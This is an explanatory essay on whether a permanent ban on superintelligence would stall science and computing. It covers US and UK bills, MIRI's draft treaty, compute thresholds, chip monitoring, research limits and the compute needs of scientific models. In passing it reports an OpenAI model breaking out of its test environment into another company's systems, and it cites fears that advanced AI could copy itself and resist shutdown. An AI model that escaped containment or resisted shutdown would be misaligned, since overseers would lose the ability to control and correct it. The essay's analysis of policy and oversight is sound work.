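# How a permanent ban on advanced AI could stall science and computing

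## The claim that banning superintelligence would stall other progress

Superintelligence usually means AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but the largest AI companies are trying to, and a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban it before anyone succeeds.

One objection to banning superintelligence is that rules strict enough to stop everyone from building it would also restrict the chips, software and research methods that medicine, climate science and ordinary computing rely on. On this view, if those rules stayed in force for centuries, the world would be poorer than it could have been and would have fewer resources to cope with a pandemic or a run of failed harvests.

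### Why some people want a ban

The case for prohibition is mostly about control. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former UK Defence Secretary Des Browne compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. People decide whether to use a bomb, but a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown, and the scientists Browne cites see no technical means of controlling one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, goes further. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty its researchers published in November 2025 opens with the view that building superhuman AI by present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it.

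Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about the social impact of AI at Stanford, thinks this is science fiction. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he argues that computers have no goals beyond the ones people give them, and that self-improvement runs into limits. For example, a programmer can cut a browser's page-fetching time from ten seconds to a tenth of a second, but no browser will ever fetch the page before the user asks for it. When an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into another company's systems, Kaplan was reassured that it then finished its assigned task and reported the results. But the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists such escapes as evidence that the companies are losing control.

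A ban could be worth considerable stagnation if MIRI is right, but it would have no benefit to justify any harm if Kaplan is right. The stagnation claim concerns only the harm a ban would do, so someone could accept it fully and still favour a ban.

Legislators in the United States and Britain took up the idea in September 2026. Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass, and Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, covering only AI that designs and builds better AI. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. More than 70 MPs and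 peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government declined, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Such private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### How developers train a model and then run it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. To train a language model, software has the model guess the next word in a stretch of text, measures how far off the guess was, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then usually add a shorter stage, post-training, that turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Nobody writes the model's abilities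 in by hand, and developers often cannot predict exactly what a larger run will produce. This is a large part of why people who want a ban try to limit what goes into training, which inspectors can measure, rather than wait to see what the trained model can do.

Policy proposals focus most on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 is an AI chip, a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning, with a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second. At that speed, one H100 would need close to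 300 years for this run. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 percent of top speed, would need about 26 days. Proposals often convert other chips into H100-equivalents so that a single limit can cover them all. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first of them GPT-4.

Inference means running a trained model. It takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model would take a fifth of a second on one H100 at full speed. This small computation recurs every time somebody uses the model, whereas the huge training computation happens only once.

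A cap on training compute would let existing models keep running. Controls on chips would affect more than training, because the same chips are used for inference and much scientific computing. MIRI's draft treaty would cap the size of training runs and monitor all but small clusters of AI chips. Hardware is easier to monitor than training runs, since Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds. A cap would also become less effective over time, because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that need less compute for a given capability, would let smaller and smaller runs produce dangerous abilities. MIRI would therefore also restrict some research, including work on more efficient AI chips.

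A narrow model does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or the weather. A general model, usually built on a language model, can work on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence as people usually imagine it would develop from general models, so a ban would hold science back much less if narrow models were enough for research. Kaplan's impression at Stanford is that researchers in fields from physics to history already credit current AI with speeding up their work.

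### Four links from a ban to lasting loss

The claim that a ban would do long-run damage is a chain of four:

1. To keep anyone from building superintelligence, the rules must reach well beyond superintelligence.
2. Rules that broad slow down computing and the sciences that use it.
3. Slower science means lower economic growth and less resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover.
4. Low resilience over centuries raises the chance of a loss from which civilization never recovers.

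Each link in the argument can fail even if the others hold. Someone who gives each of the four links a 70 percent chance of holding, if the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 24 percent chance. The size of the effect also matters, since a ban might slow science by a tenth or by nine tenths.

Kaplan argues that no test separates today's systems from superintelligent ones, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not, so an effective ban would have to stop all related work and take the leading models off the market. The bills give him some support. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, counts as superintelligent any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, a far lower bar than outdoing humans at everything. The bill would also outlaw any system with at least one of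 six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. As Del Schlangen points out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the sponsors themselves credit current models with automating such research in their press release. In Britain, under ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, people who intentionally worked towards superintelligence could not use as a defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or was an adjunct to other research.

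Supporters of a ban reply that good drafting can keep the rules from restricting other work. MIRI's treaty makes exceptions for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. ControlAI's draft would require the minister to show Parliament that the precautions for developers restrict no more than the threat requires. Casar told reporters that the American bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These are real concessions, but a legislature can tighten a loose definition more easily than it can make up for a chip that nobody was allowed to design. An exception for medicine would not help a hospital much if its next computer needed that chip.

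Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in an op-ed for The Dispatch that a ban "would halt scientific progress", according to ITIF's summary. He argues that today's AI already drives breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research, and that nations which restrict inquiry have historically fallen behind. He would prefer that governments monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Castro said in an ITIF statement (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medicine and research, raise productivity and lower household costs. He also said that the dangers are largely speculative and that China would continue developing AI regardless.

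"Halt" is surely too strong, since science advanced for centuries without AI, but "slow" is a serious possibility. Castro's two statements describe different losses. The breakthroughs that today's systems produce are at risk only if the ban reaches those systems, which he mostly assumes it would. The gains from more capable systems include some that the ban would prevent directly and others that it would prevent as a side effect. A cure that only a superintelligence could find would be lost however the ban was drafted. Better drafting could reduce collateral stagnation, which is progress lost in fields the ban did not aim at because they share chips, methods, people or models with superintelligence research.

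Castro's point about China is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the chain of argument. If China carries on, American science may fall behind, but the world's science does not stall. Centuries of general stagnation would require a worldwide ban that holds. MIRI hopes to negotiate such a ban, and Andrea Miotti asks for one on ControlAI's behalf in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

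For the third link, Kaplan offers a thought experiment in which people could use AI to design a deadly virus, but could also use the same AI to design a vaccine against it, perhaps even a universal one. He argues similarly that if AI is held back, we may never get the tools to deal with asteroid strikes, runaway climate change, or famine after supply chains or power grids collapse. This argument fails where the obstacle is something other than knowledge. A country can have a vaccine design but lack the factories, trial volunteers or political will to use it. Sanders's office also notes that people have already used AI to create new viruses, so slowing AI would remove some dangers as well as some defences, and the net effect depends on which loss is greater.

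The fourth link depends on whether societies adapt, since a world with slow science might still repair its defences about as fast as new dangers appeared. Someone who accepts the first two links but doubts the last two would expect humanity to end up somewhat poorer but no closer to ruin.

### A pause, a conditional halt and a permanent prohibition

People use "ban" for proposals that end in very different ways. A pause lasts for a set time, a few years at most. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop for at least six months, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also stopped.

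A conditional halt has no fixed end date and lasts until stated conditions are met. Most advocates of a halt want this kind. Browne signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and the public broadly consents, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent figures. MIRI's position is similar. The title of its treaty refers to preventing the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and MIRI describes the added time as breathing room for research into safe design. The American bill's "pause" on advanced AI is also a conditional halt, because it ends when a regulator has rules in place.

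A permanent prohibition is one that has no end date or that governments keep extending indefinitely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and are among the firmest opponents of superintelligence, do not want one. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, they argue that it can't, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or a rogue actor would get around the rules. They allow that humanity could in theory stay at its present level forever, but they guess that this would take draconian control of people's thoughts and activities. Even without such control, they would think it a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars. They propose holding off superintelligence until biotechnology has made human researchers smart enough to get the transition right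 on the first attempt.

The claim that progress would stall for centuries applies to a permanent ban, which most advocates of a halt do not ask for. But the American bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and ControlAI's draft sets no end date. A conditional halt can also become permanent. A condition such as "scientific consensus" has no deadline, and scientists may struggle to agree that a system is safe when the law forbids them to build anything like it. Under MIRI's draft, fundamental changes need consensus on a council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block a relaxation. A state could leave on twelve months' notice, but the council could use those months to ensure that the state left without the means to build superintelligence.

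Duration matters this much because the danger in the fourth link is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Building superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, which the world runs once, as it moves from one technological condition to another. As an illustration, if weaker defences added a 0.1 percent chance of irrecoverable collapse each year, a five-year pause would add about half a percent in total, and three centuries of prohibition would add about 26 percent.

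## How broad the rules must be to block superintelligence

Nobody can be sure what a model will do until developers have trained it, so a law that banned only superintelligence would usually take effect too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, limits training compute, though its drafters write that they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do. The draft gives specific numbers and explains most of them, so it shows more clearly than the bills do how broad a ban must be before its own drafters expect it to work.

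### What the draft treaty would restrict

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24. The cap would therefore stop developers from repeating some past training runs, as well as from attempting larger ones.

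For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspectors, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions, including for medical technology, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP.

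The draft has a separate rule for older models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run them. Since nobody could realistically prevent this, the draft caps further training of those models at 10^23 FLOP, which would rule out large modifications.

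These rules can work only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires AI chips that share a location or a fast network to be kept at a declared, monitored site if their combined computing speed exceeds that of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals but would cover every supercomputer. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the clusters. Large data centres could stay where they were and in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work. If the inspectors could not be sure enough of that, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

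The number 16 comes from the training thresholds. The H100's top speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second is for a 16-bit number format, and it roughly doubles in a less precise 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The sum is then:

- 16 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP a second
- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
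- 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or two years

A group with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week. Reaching the banned level would take two years of nonstop use, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical. Both times would double in the 16-bit format.

### How better methods wear down a cap

The two-year figure holds only if training methods do not improve, and they have been improving quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute a developer needs for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If methods improve by a factor g each year, a model that needs C operations today will need C ÷ g^t after t years, so the requirement falls by a factor F in ln F ÷ ln g years. At threefold a year, a hundredfold fall takes 4.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.2 years. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP today, which is banned, would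 then need 10^22, which 16 unmonitored chips can do in a week.

The protection would weaken well before that. After eight months of such progress, the two-year run would take only one year. To keep the same margin, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit by two-thirds each year, to about five chips after one year and to a single H100 after two and a half. Smaller clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could locate a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but the search may become quite difficult below 100. If progress continued, the rules would eventually have to cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor those, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

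*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites newer estimates of yearly gains that range from 3 to 60 times. At 60 times a year, the hundredfold fall takes 1.1 years instead of 4.2, and the chip limit would have to drop from 16 to one in about eight months. With a range that wide, a government that signed the treaty could not know whether its thresholds would last about four years or little more than one.

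Even at the slow end of the range, algorithmic progress has already weakened the draft's threshold. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expected it to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. By December 2026, after about 16 months of threefold yearly progress, a training run of that size would match one that took a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 needed. The draft leaves some room for this progress, and its technical body could propose a lower threshold, but each reduction would bring more ordinary work under the ban.

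A cap might slow its own erosion. Researchers need computers to discover better methods, so with fewer computers they might discover less. Barnett (2025) tested this idea against history in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models with published weights, and worked out from the original papers how much computation each innovation had taken.

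Many of the 36 innovations had taken very little compute. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. At the speed used in the calculation above, 16 H100s could do all of the transformer paper's computation in about 42 minutes. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training runs. These were typically faster ways to do the same mathematics, though researchers might still need many chips to test them.

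Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made under a strict cap. Limiting each project to the compute that trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the list, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. MIRI's draft would let researchers use 16 H100s without monitoring, so it would have blocked even fewer innovations.

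The study may understate or overstate the effect of a cap. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and other teams often spend far more computation later to confirm that a method works at scale, so these innovations took more computation than his figures show. He also had no data from closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers under a cap would use computation more sparingly, so more than half of the innovations might have survived. Among innovations that needed real training runs, the computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median one would take 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might well slow progress.

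### Why the draft restricts research

Because a cap becomes less effective over time, the draft also restricts research on better ways to train general models, on training them across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. An international office would sort this work into "controlled" research, which scientists could do under monitoring, and "banned" research, which governments would have to prevent. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. The draft's exceptions for science and medicine would cover a project only if it did not advance general AI abilities.

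The restrictions could also spread beyond machine learning, the family of methods behind today's models. Scher and colleagues say that brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and older, logic-based AI might need limits if they began to lead towards superintelligence. A new approach might need far fewer chips, in which case the thresholds governments had set for today's methods would give no protection.

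After the 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* asked whether a moratorium would cover only the training of large systems or also related technologies that might let people build powerful AI with less training. MIRI says it must cover both. The Brookings commentary also argued that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power, unlike uranium centrifuges, are easy to get and have endless legitimate uses. This now looks too pessimistic for the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. But as methods improve, training needs fewer chips and violations become harder to detect, which is the strongest reason to include research in the ban.

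Enforcing such limits would mean tracking people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and think a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main chip companies, and at least several million have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

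Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Why a research ban?* that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private. They guess that a ban on publishing such algorithms would still deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, leaving few enough violators for police and intelligence agencies to handle. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but accept that the limits within AI may have to be somewhat broad. Their hope is more plausible for some methods than for others. AdamW, one of Barnett's 36 innovations, adjusts a model's parameters during training, and developers use it in all sorts of models, including scientific ones. The ban could cover a future method like AdamW even if it would be useful to weather forecasters.

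How well a research ban works matters much more if the ban is permanent. Suppose enforcement cut the yearly gain in training efficiency from threefold to 5 percent. The compute needed for a given capability would still fall a hundredfold in about 94 years. At 1 percent a year, it would take about 460 years. Training efficiency must have some limit, but Scher and colleagues point out that today's models need far more data than people do to learn, which suggests that the limit is far off. A conditional halt of ten or twenty years could tolerate gains this slow. A ban meant to last for centuries would need to stop algorithmic progress almost completely, or else widen its other rules over the decades.

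Supporters can fairly answer that inspection would improve too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can securely report their activity. Inspectors could then monitor these chips without gathering them in one place. Better monitoring would make each rule less intrusive, but the number of computers that needed monitoring would still grow.

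### Why delay makes the rules wider

Under the draft, people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues allowed this because, in August 2025, no model seemed capable of substantially speeding up the creation of superintelligence just by being run. They warn that if someone trains such a model before a ban begins, governments will have to control inference as well as training.

Controlling inference is a much bigger job than controlling training. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Inspectors trying to prevent training can concentrate on large data centres, but to stop a dangerous model from running, they would have to watch every small cluster that could hold it, including many below the 16-chip limit. They would also have to examine what the model was being used for, or allow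 only approved models, because a hospital and an AI laboratory might run the same model on the same chips for different purposes.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do enormous harm directly, if it could substantially help to build such a model, or if people could modify it to do either. An AI system that does AI research might meet this definition even if it looks harmless in everyday use. It would also undermine the research ban, because interviewing a few thousand scientists does little to prevent discoveries that software can make.

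Governments could not solve the problem by ordering the model's deletion. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and training leaves copies on many chips. Nobody can yet reliably prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Once a developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have downloaded them, and no authority can recall those copies. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and continued algorithmic progress. He thinks states' refusal to accept inspections is reversible.

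So how broad the rules must be depends a good deal on how close today's models are to doing AI research. AI companies published several measurements of this in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Its model Claude led about 26 percent of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it entirely on its own. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had other copies of Claude rate them, so the exact percentages are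 somewhat uncertain, but the increase is hard to doubt.

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by its human research staff, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, the agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They did well at checking training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at complex coding for inference.

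Hours of agent work do not translate directly into progress, so an outside estimate is useful. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR spent several weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress everywhere, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the hundredfold fall would take 2.1 years.

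These systems still fall short of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Nobody had achieved this when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in mid-2026. But Scher and colleagues set a lower threshold for controlling inference: AI that can "substantially automate" AI development. By late 2026 the leading models were at least close to it. A treaty in 2025 could probably have left inference unrestricted, but one that took effect in 2028 would probably have to control it, and by then more people would depend on the models that inspectors wanted to restrict. Casar's "skinny bill", limited to AI that builds better AI, would target the development most likely to make inference controls necessary.

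Some evidence suggests that monitoring inference is workable in favourable conditions. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its own agents in August 2026, and an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act, IT之家 reports. A second system picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sent around 50 of them to human reviewers. A company can do this cheaply because it owns the computers and wants the monitor to work. A stranger with a copied model would run it on computers the company doesn't own and would not want the monitor to work.

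### A ladder of breadth

The rules for blocking superintelligence can be ordered by how many people they cover. Each has a particular weakness that pushes governments to adopt the next, broader one.

| Rule | Who or what it touches | What would force a step up |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence only | Companies that openly try to build it | Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce it |
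| Cap on training compute | Developers of large models, including some for science | Inspectors cannot check a cap without knowing where the chips are |
| Chip tracking | Chip makers, data centres, supercomputers and other clusters above the limit | Better methods let smaller clusters train the same models |
| Research limits | Machine-learning researchers, AI chip designers, universities and journals | AI systems take over the research, or a dangerous model already exists |
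| Control of inference | Everyone who runs or uses a capable model | Dangerous models can run or be trained on consumer computers |
| Limits on general computing | Owners of ordinary computers, and perhaps software and internet services | No broader rule remains |

The first three steps up are needed to enforce a ban, so a government serious about one would have to take them almost at once. Barnett thinks some limits on research would be needed to hold AI back for more than a few months. The draft treaty combines the cap, chip tracking and research limits from the start. On this evidence, a ban must reach well beyond superintelligence, at least as far as the fourth rule.

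The last two steps might not be needed. Governments would need to control inference if they acted late, or if someone trained a dangerous model in secret. They would face pressure to limit general computing only if research continued until dangerous AI was possible on a home computer. MIRI wants to restrict a few thousand researchers partly to avoid having to inspect millions of homes. Dropping the research ban because it is too broad might therefore lead to even broader restrictions later.

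Narrow rules may also redirect computing power without reducing it. In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure systems. OpenAI reported that, in the training workloads it analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent the following week, and about 85 percent of the freed chips went to other models. A cap on large training runs would probably have a similar effect across the industry. Some of the freed chips might go to permitted scientific work, which would reduce the ban's unintended harm to science. Others might go to models just below the cap, which would give regulators more reason to lower it.

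Tightening the limits would not be automatic. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If they disagreed, the limits would stay the same and give less protection each year as training methods improved.

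## Whether scientific AI can be separated from general AI

Scher and colleagues hope that MIRI's draft treaty could stop general AI while leaving scientific AI mostly alone. That depends on whether inspectors can tell the two apart. They could judge a model by how much computation its training takes, the methods used to build it, or what people use it for. At present, computation separates the two fairly well, methods do so less well, and use is becoming a poor guide.

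### What the draft would still allow

Two clauses protect science. The first, on research, lists medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks as "permitted and encouraged", provided the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. It does not raise the limits on training, so a climate model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train would still be illegal.

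The second clause allows the technical body to make exceptions for larger runs if they are for medical technology, safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or anything else the body's director-general considers safe. Climate and materials models would therefore need the director-general to judge them safe, and either the United States or China could veto an exception. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the body could give whole classes of work a presumption of approval, so that a laboratory would not have to argue its case each time.

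Even with that presumption, inspectors would still see the training data, which Scher and colleagues expect to include health records and trade secrets. The draft therefore requires supervised access, logs and protection against copying. Some hospitals and drug companies would probably train a smaller model rather than let inspectors see their data.

The exceptions are generous as written, but the condition about general abilities is their weak point, because a training method that improves a protein model may also improve a chatbot. The treaty's research office would rule on doubtful cases and could move the boundary as conditions changed.

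### How much computation scientific models need

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has catalogued 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. Those whose training compute it could find used between about 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. The largest used about a hundredth of the compute of frontier runs. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. MIRI's cap is therefore near the top of the range for biology models and far below the top for general AI.

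Developers often leave a model's total training compute out of their papers, so many published figures are estimates, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. If the developers give their hardware and training time, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and 40 percent gives a rough total. For other models, six FLOP per parameter per training token is an adequate estimate.

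| Model | Subject | Hardware or size | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Weather | 32 TPU v5 chips, 5 days | about 2.5 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | 64 TPU v3 chips, 11 days | about 3 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| Aurora | Weather and air quality | 32 A100 chips, 2.5 weeks | about 6 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
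| GraphCast | Weather | 32 TPU v4 chips, 4 weeks | about 8.5 × 10^21 | No approval needed, but close to the line |
| AlphaFold 3 | Proteins bound to other molecules | 256 A100 chips, 20 days | about 5.5 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| ESMC-6B | Protein sequences | 6 billion parameters | probably 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval needed |
| ESM3 | Protein design | 98 billion parameters | about 1.1 × 10^24 | Banned without an exception |
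| Evo 2 | DNA | 40 billion parameters | about 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned without an exception |

These figures could easily be off by a factor of two, but that matters only for models near a threshold. GraphCast is probably placed correctly. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast makes limited use of its hardware, so the assumed 40 percent of top speed is likely too high. The Evo 2 figure assumes that the largest version trained on all 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs listed in BioAtlas' *AIDO Cell 1.0*, an online catalogue entry.

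ESMC-6B is one of the leading protein models of 2026. Its developer, a research organisation, trained the ESMC family on billions of protein sequences, according to Biohub's *AI models*. Training a six-billion-parameter model for a single pass through one billion proteins, each 300 amino acids long, would take about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The model would reach the cap after training on about 28 trillion amino acids.

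The cap would not affect today's weather models and would restrict only the very largest biology models. People could keep using ESM3 and Evo 2, but nobody could train a successor of the same size without a licence. Universities produce most of the documented biology models, but the cap would affect few university groups because Epoch AI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs in the high millions of dollars. A 10^22 FLOP run should cost about a hundredth of that, or less than $100,000, so the approval rule would affect academic scientists much more often than the ban.

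Many scientists fine-tune an older model, training it a little further on specialised data, instead of training one from scratch. Of the 1,196 models, 253 were made this way. For a model as large as Evo 2, the draft's limit on further training of older models allows training on about 400 billion base pairs, the length of more than 130 human genomes. Most fine-tuning projects would fit well within that limit.

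Epoch AI also thinks that biology models are limited more by data quantity and quality than by compute. The weather results suggest the same, since ten times more training data cut Aurora's error by a factor of up to 3.2. If data is the main constraint, a compute cap would slow these fields less than the table might suggest, and governments could make up some of the loss by paying for more laboratory measurements and weather stations.

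Compute still matters, though. The ESM models get predictably better at learning biological structure as compute increases, according to Latent Space's *Biohub’s Protein World Model*, a podcast with the project's lead scientist. The largest training runs in biology also keep growing, although Villalobos and Atanasov found a marked slowdown after 2021. Epoch AI puts recent growth in training compute at about 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2-fold for specialised models such as AlphaFold. At those rates, a line of protein language models that starts at 10^22 FLOP would reach the cap in about three and a half years, and a line of specialised models in just under six. A short pause would seldom constrain them, but a permanent ban would limit the whole field unless licences to exceed the cap became routine.

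Governments might also want tighter limits on biology than on other sciences, because a model that designs useful proteins could help someone design harmful ones. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes a 2023 White House order that required developers to report on models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 FLOP. That threshold is a tenth of MIRI's cap, but exceeding it only triggered a reporting requirement. An official worried about engineered pandemics might refuse a licence to a model that posed no risk of superintelligence.

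### Where scientific models get their methods

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, has a narrow purpose, but its main parts came from work on other problems. Its core uses attention, an operation that lets a model weigh how much each part of its input matters to every other part. Attention is also the central operation in the transformer, which Google researchers designed for machine translation. Attention suits proteins because amino acids far apart in the chain may touch once the protein folds.

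A second component, a diffusion model, places the atoms. Developers train a diffusion model to remove noise that they have added to real examples. It can then start from pure noise and work towards a realistic result. The technique became practical for generating images around 2020. AlphaFold 3's developers adjusted its parameters during training with Adam, an all-purpose method from 2014 and the forerunner of AdamW.

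Protein language models are closer still to general AI. Developers hide some of the amino acids in a sequence and train the model to fill them in, much as they train a language model to predict missing words. *Large Genomics Models*, Maddison's lecture for a drug discovery course at the University of Toronto, begins with how developers train large language models and then turns to ESM2 and Evo 2.

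These methods would remain available under a ban, because the draft's list of approved techniques would presumably include all of them and binds only runs above 10^22 FLOP. The loss would come from methods that nobody had invented yet. Suppose governments had frozen the list and stopped research on general methods at the start of 2017. The transformer would not have appeared that June, and diffusion would probably not have matured three years later. AlphaFold 2 relied on attention, and AlphaFold 3 relied on attention and diffusion, so structural biologists would have had to invent substitutes themselves, with far fewer people and much less money.

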